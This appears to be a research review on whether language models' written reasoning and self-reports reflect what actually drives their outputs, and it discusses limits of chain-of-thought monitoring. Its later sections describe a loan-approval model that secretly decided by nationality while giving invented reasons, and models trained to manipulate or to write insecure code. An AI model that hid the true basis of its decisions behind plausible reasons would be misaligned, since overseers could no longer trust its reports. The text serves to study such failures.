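|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
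| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Exam questions | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model depended heavily on its chains of thought for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could answer correctly without them. On logic questions, the chains changed many answers but did not make them noticeably more accurate, so a model can depend on its chains without benefiting much from them.

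In a third test, another model reworded the start of each chain without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the original wording contained no information that only the model could use.

Researchers have since turned the cutting test into a score. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), p(k) is the probability that the model gives its answer after the first k tokens (words or parts of words) of a chain with T tokens:

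score = average over k of D(p(k), p(T))

D measures how far apart two probabilities are. A score of 0 means no cut made any difference, so the answer depended on the question alone.

A high score on a cutting test is harder to interpret, because cutting a chain removes information as well as reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) reports that when researchers rewarded models for high scores on these tests, the models wrote shorter, less informative chains, which often failed to derive the answer. If a model is close to guessing, almost any cut can change its answer.

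The effect of cutting a reasoning trace short also depends on how much work remains. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested eight models on seven benchmarks and found that late text was mostly padding on tasks where the model reached its answer early. On tasks that needed more computation, a cut at the corresponding point removed work the model was still doing.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in a chain of reasoning that had led to a correct answer, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, then gave a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic (where its normal accuracy was 86.5%), 22.3% on exam questions (74.8%) and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems (57.9%). It therefore followed the inserted error more often on tasks it was less able to do. The kind of error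 mattered much less. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, the rate of wrong answers still rose about sixteenfold between school arithmetic and a harder arithmetic task.

An unchanged answer can mean that the model ignored the error, or that it used the text and corrected the error. Jia and Mu had another model sort the unchanged answers into these two kinds, and the share it counted as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded the instructions. They also found that a model trained to reason carried fewer errors through to its answers. A low score for such a model may therefore mean that it corrects errors, rather than that its chain of thought doesn't affect its answers.

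A changed answer can also mislead about whether a model depends on the reasoning it was given. Worked solutions in a popular set of arithmetic problems end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave a small model these solutions with errors in the last third, and its accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. Without the answer line, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Most of the 76-point drop apparently came from the model's dependence on the answer line rather than on the late reasoning.

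Garcia also added a line stating a wrong answer after correct reasoning. Models with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) then got almost nothing right, but a 32-billion-parameter model gave that wrong answer only about 1% of the time. This weakness of the test may matter less for large models.

### Tasks too long for one forward pass

Models seem to depend on their chains of thought mainly when they can't do a task without them, and the network's structure helps explain why. In a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To start further computation from a late result, the model has to write that result down so that it becomes part of the input to the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) likens this use of the chain to working memory. A computation with too many successive steps for one pass must therefore go through the written text at some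 point.

Only steps that must happen one after another count towards this limit. A network can add eight numbers in three rounds, by adding four pairs, then two pairs, then one. It can also check all the letter pairs in a string at the same time. The obvious way to follow a string through a grammar's states takes one step per letter. GPT-4o scored well when it sorted letter strings immediately, so it could do much of that task without a chain of thought, and there is no structural reason to expect its answers to depend on one.

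Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated an upper limit on how many simple operations, such as one addition or multiplication, Google's Gemma 3 models can perform in sequence between one written token and the next. The limit is at most 11,662 operations for the largest model and at most 4,490 for the smallest. Doubling the length of the input adds only 20 operations to the largest model's limit.

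The amount of reasoning that models can do without writing it out has risen slowly as they have improved. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current leading models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that the length of tasks that models can do without written reasoning is doubling about half as fast as the length of tasks they can do with it. Sheffield and colleagues warn that the amount of unwritten reasoning could increase greatly if developers adopt designs that feed a network's internal activity back into it without turning it into words.

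Text can help a model for reasons unrelated to its content. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with rows of dots and found that the dots did not improve accuracy, but more recent models benefit from such filler. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of maths problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when a meaningless sequence of numbers came before the answer.

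Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a larger effect in DeepSeek V3, whose accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31% to 61% with filler. They could read intermediate results from the network's internal activity at the filler positions. When they replaced that activity with activity from a different problem, the answer changed about a third of the time.

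Filler lets a network do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, because the dots don't pass results back to the first layer. It also doesn't always help, as the sonnets and countdowns showed. Still, if deleting a chain of thought lowers a model's accuracy, the cause may be the loss of the extra tokens rather than the reasoning in them. Replacing the chain with filler of the same length helps to distinguish the two.

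### A necessary chain can still leave out a cause

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that even when a model needs its written reasoning, only some of the reasoning is guaranteed to appear in the text. Earlier experiments had found that models followed hints without mentioning them, but mostly on questions they could answer without a chain of thought. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, looked for omissions on tasks where the model needed one.

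They had Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records. There were ten possible diagnoses, and each record listed 22 items such as age, sex and laboratory values. The researchers counted a chain as necessary if the model, when made to answer at once, gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1%. They then deleted one item from the record, had the model write at least a thousand new chains, and compared how often it was right with and without that item:

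minimum share influenced = (accuracy with the item − accuracy without it) ÷ accuracy with the item

If the model is right 50% of the time when the record gives the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, then sex must have contributed to at least a fifth of the right answers. On average, sex actually contributed to at least 19% of the right answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" contributed to at least 24%. Another model checked the chains and found that they almost never used these items in the reasoning, as opposed to just repeating them from the record.

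One possible explanation is that the chain did the difficult part of the diagnosis and the patient's sex affected the answer only at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took chains that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the point where it settled on an answer. They then added the sex to the record, left the chain unchanged and asked for the answer again. Adding the sex this way had only about 7% of the full effect. For the thyroxine entry, the figure was about 14%.

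Most of the influence therefore came through the chain, even though the chain did not mention it. Bürger and colleagues don't know how this happens. Perhaps the patient's sex affects which laboratory values the model discusses or how much weight it gives them. Even if the answer depended on every step of such a chain, a reader who followed them all might not learn that the patient's sex had affected the answer.

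The method estimates how many answers an item influenced but can't identify which ones. It would also give a perfect score to a model whose chains of thought always listed every item as used. The largest model tested had 31 billion parameters.

Bürger and colleagues expect chains of thought to reveal more about a consideration when the model needs many consecutive forward passes to deal with it. An experiment by Emmons and colleagues (2025) probably met that condition, and its chains revealed nearly everything the researchers were looking for. A patient's sex can influence a diagnosis without needing many passes, and the same is probably true of a familiar letter pair in a string.

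## Stating a simple rule that the model's classifications follow

A model can use a familiar letter pair without putting it into words. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested models on rules that are easier to report. Like Reber's experiment, their test, ArticulateRules, involves sorting new items after seeing examples and stating the rule. But each rule fits in a short sentence, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They also tell the model in the prompt that the pattern is simple and can be expressed in plain English, so a model that sorts by such a rule should have little trouble stating it.

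### Five words and a label

ArticulateRules has 29 kinds of rule for classifying strings of five lower-case words or numbers. Some require the input to contain, repeat, start with or leave out a particular word. Others combine two conditions, such as containing a particular word and containing a digit. Still others concern order, such as whether the words are in alphabetical order. A program fills in the particular words, so each kind of rule yields many puzzles. The prompt labels each example True or False.

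Ordinary examples can't distinguish between nearly identical rules. If "dog" appears only in lower case, nobody can tell whether the rule also covers "DOG". Sherburn and colleagues therefore altered inputs in 15 ways. In the table, each alteration turns an input that follows the rule into one that breaks it.

| Rule | Ordinary input | Altered input | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "receive" | star receive lamp rose silk | star recieve lamp rose silk | misspelling |
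| Starts with "bush" | bush field lion river ring | shrub field lion river ring | synonym |
| Second word is "fire" | gate fire bird clay shoe | gate bird clay shoe fire | moved word |

A model that accepts "shrub field lion river ring" may be classifying inputs by the meaning of the first word. Other alterations change capitalization, put spaces inside a word, or replace the whole input with an instruction to label it True.

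### Sorting well and stating badly

In the first experiment, the prompt contained 64 labelled examples, half of them altered. Altered test inputs had a kind of alteration that did not appear in the examples. The researchers then tested whether each model could state the rule, or pick the right one from two options, for the three kinds of rule on which it had classified ordinary inputs best.

| Model | Ordinary inputs sorted correctly | Altered inputs sorted correctly | Right rule picked from two | Rule stated correctly |
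|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |

In 96 chances each to state a rule, GPT-4 succeeded 69 times, GPT-3 seven times and Curie once. Two other small models, Ada and Babbage, never succeeded. When choosing between two rules, every model except GPT-4 did about as well as guessing.

Curie's failure to state the rule is hard to interpret because it got a quarter of the altered inputs wrong, so it probably wasn't following the rule. GPT-3 followed its rules much more closely and still could not state them. But OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-3 only to continue text, while it had also trained GPT-4 to answer questions, which may account for some of the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

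### Training GPT-3 on the rules

GPT-3 could reliably classify inputs by only a few of the 29 kinds of rule, and rewording the prompt or asking for reasoning did not help. Sherburn and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 300 puzzles, after which it scored above 90% on 20 kinds of rule. They kept ten kinds that it now classified perfectly and fine-tuned it on 500 more puzzles with altered inputs, after which it scored above 90% on both ordinary and altered inputs for all ten. GPT-3 still had to work out each rule from the 32 labelled examples in the prompt, because the particular words changed from puzzle to puzzle.

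When asked to state the rules, the model got none of 200 right. The researchers then trained it on correct explanations for nine of the ten kinds of rule and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. It still scored 0% on seven kinds, but scored 40% on rules requiring two words in alphabetical order, 15% on rules requiring a word and a digit, and 5% on rules requiring a single word.

These scores hide some partial knowledge. For a rule that the input ends with "sharp", the model answered that the input contains the word "sharp" and a noun. That is wrong, but it names the right word, and someone sorting by it would get many inputs right. Dienes and colleagues, who applied people's stated rules to the test strings, would have given it some credit. Sherburn and colleagues gave credit only for a statement equivalent to the right one, with GPT-4 as the marker. (GPT-4's marks agreed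 with a human's about 95% of the time.)

GPT-3, like people, was better at choosing the right rule than at stating it. Before any training on explanations, it chose correctly more than half the time for six of the ten kinds of rule. After training on this kind of question, it did so for nine. Some of its early results were much worse than guessing. It chose correctly only 8% of the time when the rule was that the input does not start with a certain word, and 17% when the rule was that the input does not contain a certain word. It may have favoured rules that require a word to be present. A model could also choose correctly by picking the option that most resembles the inputs, so a right choice doesn't show that it can identify how it classifies them.

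Nobody knows why GPT-3 learned to classify so much better than it learned to explain. Sherburn and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuning may have added little more than a simple final step that turns the network's activity into a label, which would give the model nothing it could put into words.

### Different rules, same labels

A model may sort well by a rule the experimenter never thought of. Sherburn and colleagues allow for this by accepting any statement that describes the model's own labels over a wide range of ordinary and altered inputs, so an apprentice who said he went by the yellow patch would get credit even though the greengrocer went by sugar. They read 200 statements from the first experiment and hundreds from the fine-tuned models, but found no acceptable rule other than the intended one. Every other statement contradicted the examples.

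Even if a rule predicts a model's label for every test input, that doesn't prove the model follows it. The model might follow the rule "contains the word 'lizard'" or the rule "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word. The two rules give the same label to every input without "zyrpluk", so even a million ordinary test inputs would not distinguish them. A researcher could test inputs containing "zyrpluk", but there would always be similar rules with other made-up words left to test.

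The researchers answer that such rules are unlikely and that close agreement is good enough. To check how close the agreement was, they trained versions of GPT-3 without one kind of alteration and then tested them on that kind. The models scored above 90% on all ten kinds of rule when the new inputs were instructions to label them True, on six when there were spaces inside words, and on only three when a word had formatting marks around it. So GPT-3 was following the rules only approximately. "Contains the word 'lizard'" can still be a good description of a model's behavior if the exceptions are rare, but it may be a poor one for someone who needs to know how the model handles unusual inputs.

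### Solving the puzzle afresh

A model can state the right rule without reporting anything about its own decisions. In ArticulateRules, a model classifies inputs in one prompt and states the rule in another, which contains labelled examples and the question "What is the most likely pattern being used to label the inputs above?" As with Ma and Xu's seven questions about a grammar, the model could answer this from the labelled examples alone.

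The model could arrive at "contains the word 'lizard'" in two ways. It may have an internal representation of the rule that produces both its labels and its statement. Or it may work out the rule anew when asked for it, with no access to whatever produced its labels.

Suppose GPT-4 sorted inputs by their overall resemblance to the examples, but was also good at finding patterns when asked for one. It would state the lizard rule just as often as a model that sorted by it, so the statement would have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and be no evidence of how GPT-4 had sorted. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish these two cases, and call a high score necessary but not sufficient for faithful explanation. A low score is more informative, at least for a model that can put such rules into words, because the model would have given the right answer either by reporting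 the rule it had used or by working the rule out afresh from the examples.

A faithful report of the rule the model follows would differ from a rule worked out afresh from the examples when the model makes systematic mistakes. Suppose it keeps accepting "recieve", although the examples show that misspellings don't count. A faithful report would mention that close misspellings are acceptable, while a fresh solution would just be "contains 'receive'". None of the statements that the researchers read described a model's own departures from the intended rule. This is consistent with the models working out the rule afresh, but the researchers mostly studied models and rules with few departures to describe.

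### When the stated rule comes first

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) had GPT-4 state a rule and classify objects by it in the same response. They used 112 rules from an earlier experiment in which people learned made-up adjectives such as "wudsy". GPT-4 saw the objects as short descriptions, such as "medium blue rectangle", in sets of one to five. For each new set, it saw the correct labels for all the earlier sets, stated a rule and then labelled the new objects. The researchers turned the rules into computer code to see which labels each rule implied.

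In 34 of the rules, whether an object was wudsy depended only on its own features, as in "blue or small". The other 78 also depended on the other objects in the set, as in "same color as another object".

| | Object's own features | Rest of the set involved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that fitted its stated rule | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| Correct labels in earlier sets that fitted its stated rule | 90.1% | 76.6% |
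| GPT-4's labels that were correct, last quarter of the task | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| Final stated rules equivalent to the experimenter's rule | 44.1% | 0% |

(The first two figures in the right-hand column come from a random fifth of those rules.)

The 96.3% for the simpler rules is weaker evidence than the result in the right-hand column. GPT-4's stated rules fitted about 90% of the correct labels for the simpler rules, so a model that labelled everything correctly and ignored its own statement would have matched it about 90% of the time. In the right-hand column, the stated rules fitted only 77% of the correct labels but 95.5% of GPT-4's own, so GPT-4 mostly labelled objects as its stated rule required even when the rule was wrong. In one case, the correct rule was "same color as another object", but GPT-4 stated a list of large circles, medium triangles and small circles that weren't green.

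Loo and colleagues conclude that the statements and labels probably came from a shared representation inside the model. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 read the rule it had just written and applied it, as it might with a chain of thought. Stating a rule first also changed some of its labels, as reasoning first did when GPT-4o sorted letter strings. On the simpler rules, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of the late objects correctly without being asked for a rule, and 93.4% when it had to state one.

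The people in the original experiment also described their rules. Their descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to be using, and the experimenters did not analyse the descriptions.

### Intervening on the label and the rule

A preliminary student paper from Brown University, *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), used the same kind of task with a small Llama 3 model. The model labeled an object before stating the rule, so the label couldn't depend on the written rule. If a single internal rule produced both the label and the stated rule, a change to it that flipped the label should also change the stated rule. The label could flip without the stated rule changing if the model worked out a rule separately when asked for one.

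The researchers ran the model once normally and once with a disturbance that reversed its label. They then copied internal activity from one run into the other, a few layers and text positions at a time. For the rules "not a circle" and "blue or a circle", copying at some of these places flipped the label, but the stated rule never changed with it.

Two further tests suggest that the model made up a rule to fit the examples, the object and whatever label appeared in the text. In one, the researchers kept the examples the same but gave the model a different object with the same correct label. The stated rule changed about 80% of the time. In the other, they swapped the label the model had just written, for instance from False to True, before it stated the rule. The rule then changed about 90% of the time.

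This evidence is tentative. The model was too small to label objects and state rules reliably in the same response, and the copying test covered only two rules. The results are also hard to reconcile, because if swapping the written label usually changes the stated rule, flipping the label from inside the network should often have changed it too. We also don't know how often the stated rule changes after an irrelevant edit to the prompt, so we can't tell how much of the 80% was instability. Two much larger Llama models did better than GPT-4 at labelling objects and stating rules, so the same interventions might turn out differently on them.

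### Newer models

GPT-4 is now an old model, and its successors would probably state most of the rules in ArticulateRules correctly. On harder puzzles, what models can do still differs from what they can state.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 480 puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a transformation. The models had to state the transformation and apply it to a new grid. When the grids were presented as tables of numbers, with one number for each colour, o3 got about 76% right, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures. The three models' stated rules matched the grids they produced in 92% to 98% of cases.

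About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. The figure for people was about 7%, although the researchers could not classify nearly a fifth of people's rules. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the colours that occur least often and choose the one with the second-smallest code number. This rule worked on the examples and gave the right answer, even though the code numbers were arbitrary.

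Such a strange rule may well be faithful, because an explanation made up to sound plausible would more likely have mentioned the middle. A researcher could check by giving the colours new code numbers. If Claude used the rule it stated, its answer should change as the rule predicts.

Beger and colleagues also ran 48 of the puzzles three times. They grouped the stated rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples some other way and those that were wrong. For each model, the rule fell into the same group all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles. This variation is a problem for any test that, like ArticulateRules, asks for the rule in a separate prompt. Even if the model states the rule it would use in that prompt, it may have used a different one when it classified the examples.

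When the models received the grids as pictures, they were better at stating rules than at following them. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%, often because it misread the picture.

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, with a text adventure game. A player might have to work out from other adventurers' stories that a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that defeats it, and its role the colour. The researchers scored how well each model described the hidden rule and, separately, how efficiently it won. With n attempts allowed and success on attempt t, the efficiency was:

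efficiency = (n ÷ t − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

A player with ten attempts scores 1 for winning on the first, 0.44 for winning on the second, and 0 for winning on the tenth.

Across 48 combinations of model and task, scores for describing the rule correlated at 0.54 with scores for winning efficiently. The correlation was 0.85 for the seven people who played. People also beat the best model by a much wider margin at describing the rules (30%) than at playing (13%). A correlation across tasks doesn't show that a stated rule guided any particular move, since easy tasks raise both scores. The exceptions are still informative, because some models, Gemini especially, won fairly often while describing almost none of the rules correctly.

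These models may not have been using a rule. When few weapons appear in the stories, a player can often win by trying one of them. In one type of task, the researchers varied how many stories two of the models saw. The models' success rose and fell with the chance that such a guess would work, not with how much the stories revealed about the rule.

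## Describing what was learned from examples no longer in view

A model that states the right rule while the labelled examples are still in its prompt may have derived its answer directly from those examples. ArticulateRules had this weakness, and so did Ma and Xu's seven questions about a grammar. Fine-tuning removes it because a researcher can question the model in a new conversation without examples. Similarly, Reber asked his participants about strings they could no longer see.

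A correct answer does not always show that the model can report what it learned, because the model may have guessed an obvious rule or noticed a pattern in decisions it had just written down. A strict test therefore requires knowledge that nobody would guess, with the decisions and the reports collected in separate conversations.

### A hundred characters with random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, designed an experiment that does both, which Atkinson and colleagues later adapted. They made up 100 agents and gave each one a single kind of thing to choose. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes. For each agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the agent preferred whichever option had the higher score:

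score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

The w's are the agent's weights and the a's are the option's attributes, put on a common scale. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1 and Macbeth's weights, which are invented here, are −80 for ceiling height and 40 for natural light. If the other attributes are equal, a condo with the highest ceilings and the most light scores −40, and one with the lowest ceilings and the least light scores 0. Macbeth chooses the second, which one would not predict from common sense.

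The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent, or 5,000 in all. The training data showed which option the agent preferred but did not include the agent's weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each agent, each in a separate conversation. The researchers used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted these choices, and took them as estimates of the weights the model was using.

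To collect reports, they showed the model pairs of options again and asked it to rate how heavily it was weighting each attribute, from −100 to 100. They told it not to say which option it preferred, so it had no decision of its own to refer to. They asked ten times per agent, in separate conversations, and averaged the answers.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in weights and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
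| Weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights used and weights reported by the model before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row controls for common sense. Fine-tuning had not completely replaced the models' ordinary preferences, so a model's reports could have been partly accurate just because it assumed that Macbeth, like most people, enjoys natural light. The original models could make the same assumption, but their reports were almost unrelated to the weights in use.

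### What a correlation of 0.54 is worth

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line prediction from the other set accounts for. The correlation here is 0.54 and its square is 0.29, so GPT-4o's reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights it used.

Weights spread evenly between −100 and 100 have a standard deviation of about 58, so someone who predicted each weight without the report would typically be off by that much. With the report, they would still be off by about 49. The reports would give the correct direction of a preference (whether Macbeth likes or dislikes high ceilings) roughly two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. They are evidence about the knowledge used, but a reader who relied on one of them for a particular attribute would often be wrong.

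Measurement error may explain some of the shortfall, since fifty choices don't determine five weights exactly. A correlation also ignores scale, so a model that halved every weight in its reports would get the same score.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models further on accurate reports for half of the agents, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, which correspond to 55% and 56% of the variation. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the highest correlation found between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80. Other studies found people much less accurate, and the models needed special training to come near 0.80.

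The improvement carried over to preferences the models had not been trained to have. The researchers tested the models on 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The models had to rely on their own ideas of what each character might like. Training on accurate reports raised the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

This result shows that the training taught the models more than the built-in weights of particular agents. It is weaker evidence that the models have special knowledge of themselves, because here common sense could also explain the result. Atkinson and colleagues found that most of their models could describe their preferences better than chance before any fine-tuning, and they suspect that the same common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. Training may have taught the models to express that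 common sense as accurate numbers.

### Does the report depend on the preferences?

Plunkett and colleagues call their questions "introspection prompts" but say they don't know whether the models introspect. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have separately trained the model to choose low ceilings and to say that Macbeth likes them. The model's report would then be accurate without depending on whatever produces its choices. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this possibility "causal bypassing" and argue in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that it affects many experiments of this kind.

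*Can LLMs Introspect?* describes the experiment as the most carefully controlled positive result of its type, but raises a similar doubt, that the model may have stored a fact about its preferences and retrieved it when asked. The weights are also stable traits of an agent, so even a correct report of them doesn't describe what happened inside the network during a particular choice.

The difference matters when one habit changes without the other. Suppose the greengrocer's training gave her apprentice two habits, picking melons with a yellow patch and saying "yellow patch" when anyone asks how he picks. If she later rewards him for picking by smell, without ever discussing it, he may change how he picks but still talk about the patch. His statement was good evidence of how he picked only while the two habits happened to agree.

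Atkinson and colleagues looked for evidence in the weights of open models that choices and reports have a common source. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one described its choices accurately. They then estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a measure where 1 means that the same parts contribute to both in the same proportions, the models that described their choices accurately averaged 0.34 and the others averaged 0.08.

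They checked this by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the effect, so their reports seem to draw on some of what drives their choices. However, the two groups overlapped, and the measure can't establish this for a single model. Atkinson and colleagues raise the possibility that an accurate model with a low score is a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but unconnected to the process they describe.

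Reports were also more accurate when models held their preferences in earlier layers. In a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, training all the layers produced poor reports, while training only the first 10, 15 or 20 produced much better ones. Training only later layers produced reports that were unrelated to the model's choices or even opposite to them. The researchers hypothesize that the parts of the network that put knowledge into words can use only what reaches them from earlier layers.

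### Reporting a tendency

Betley and colleagues (2025), whose work Plunkett and colleagues built on, fine-tuned models on examples of a general tendency and then asked them to describe themselves, which required less precision than reporting five numbers. In one setting, a model learned to choose risky options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller, certain reward. The examples did not identify the risky option. When asked how it decides between two lotteries, the model answered that it was risk-seeking.

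Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these settings with open models. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model trained to take risks described itself correctly every time, and a model trained to write insecure code did so 82% of the time. In the third setting, the model was trained to manipulate another person into saying a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it first. It correctly reported its target word 72% of the time for "ring" and 68% for "spring".

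The experiment also includes a rough check on whether the models were guessing. The researchers took the change that training on risky choices had made and used it in a model they asked about insecure code. They also used the change from training on insecure code in a model they asked about risky choices. The models then gave the description the researchers were looking for in only 10% to 22% of answers, so the questions alone were evidently not enough to prompt it.

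In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that such fine-tuning, in a model that had learned to be careful, had in effect added the same pattern of activity to the network whatever the text was about, including a passage on the Battle of Trafalgar. The words closest to this pattern included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". When the researchers trained such a pattern directly and added it to an unmodified model, that model also made the kind of choice the pattern was trained to produce and described itself accordingly.

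They suggest that the original model already had a representation of risk, which many parts of the network use, and that training strengthens it, changing both the model's choices and its answers about itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, takes this as a sign that the reports are at least partly introspective, since the same internal change produces both the choices and the reports. But strengthening this representation might bring risk into the model's answers on many subjects. A self-report should concern the model in particular, which a researcher could test by also asking the model how much risk other people take.

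### Tasks that models learned but could not explain

In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026), Ryd tested whether models can describe a whole procedure. He fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on four tasks that they had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

The simplest task was to put a list of numbers in increasing order. In the second task, the prompt contained two tables, one matching Greek letters to numbers and one matching numbers to colours. Given two letters, the model had to find both numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger and look up the colour of the result. For example, if alpha is 9 and beta is 4, the answer is the colour listed for 5. The instructions didn't mention subtraction. Both tables changed with every example, so the model couldn't memorise answers.

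The third task was an invented game on a board of 16 squares. Each player has one piece, which can capture only when it moves from a "hot" square. Hot squares alternate with the other squares, like the two colors on a chessboard. The fourth task was to find the first move in chess puzzles.

After the model gave an answer, Ryd asked it to justify that answer. For every task except chess, he also asked it in a separate conversation what the rules were. Another model, which had the correct rules, graded the replies.

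Accuracy rose on all four tasks, but the models could explain what they were doing only on the sorting task. For the board game they made up rules, such as one about the square between the two pieces being hot. Since the models played well, they can't have been choosing moves by rules like these. The lookup task gives the clearest evidence of a gap between the models' explanations and the knowledge they used, because a model could hardly get the colours right without computing the difference between the two numbers. With chess, a model might have used its own method that the marker did not recognise.

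Even the success on sorting is doubtful, because a model justifying its answer has the sorted list in front of it and could see from the list that the numbers increase. In the separate conversations, the models were less reliable and sometimes described an alphabetical order instead.

Increasing order is also the first rule most people would guess. Ryd showed how much this matters with another version of the lookup task, in which the model had to add the two numbers. After training, the model often stated the addition rule correctly, but it had named addition about as often before training, when it had no learned rule to report. Its correct statements therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

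Any experiment in which a model names a rule needs a baseline measure of how often the model names that rule before training. Untrained groups serve the same purpose in artificial-grammar experiments.

Ryd also trained both models on the board game by rewarding the right move, and let them reason in writing. They learned to play, but their written reasoning about the rules was incoherent or unreadable, and they still could not state the rules afterwards. gpt-oss-20b continued to answer that it did not know them.

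### A reason that never appeared

*Do models say what they learn?* (2025) describes an experiment that also rewarded a model only for its decisions and the format of its reply, but used a much simpler rule. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was given descriptions of people applying for a $5,000 loan, with details such as age, occupation, income and nationality. The model had to write out its reasoning and then recommend approving or rejecting the loan. It earned the full reward for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

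After training, the model followed this rule in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. It mentioned nationality in 44% of its replies, about as often as before training, but usually while repeating the applicant's details and never as a reason.

The model gave other reasons instead. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, the applicant was a 65-year-old administrator whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090 a year. The model approved the Canadian's loan, calling the shortfall a minor concern, but rejected the American's because, it wrote, he might struggle to repay and was close to retirement.

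The researchers then took 1,200 replies that did not mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the written reasoning and asked for the recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. So the recommendation mostly followed the reasoning, but nationality had influenced the reasoning itself, much as a patient's sex did in the thyroid diagnoses. A reader who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the stated reasons would have found little wrong.

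Two things could have led the model to leave nationality out of its explanations. Its instructions were to judge whether the applicant would repay, and its earlier training had probably discouraged it from openly judging people by nationality. But when the researchers rewarded it for deciding by education or occupation, which a lender might reasonably consider, it still based its decisions almost entirely on whichever attribute was rewarded, but gave it as a reason only some of the time.

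Counting mentions can also make a model look more faithful than it is. In one version, the model learned to approve applicants who spent more than they earned and reject those who didn't. It often mentioned net income in its replies, so the model grading them gave it credit. But it wrote that a $90 surplus left too little room for more debt and that a $940 deficit was not significant. Each explanation mentions the right attribute, but taken together, their reasoning can't be the rule the model learned.

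Plunkett and colleagues note that studies of written reasoning usually measure what a model mentions unprompted, while theirs measured what it can report when asked directly. The loan model might have reported using nationality if someone had asked it to rate the importance of each attribute. The omission shows that its written reasons were a poor guide to its decisions, but not that it was unable to give better ones.

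### Why some knowledge is easier to describe

The models that could describe what they had learned reported a tendency or a set of weights, where each weight is one number. An account of the lookup task has to include two searches, a subtraction and a third search, in that order. Ryd notes that earlier successes had involved single pieces of a computation rather than a whole one.

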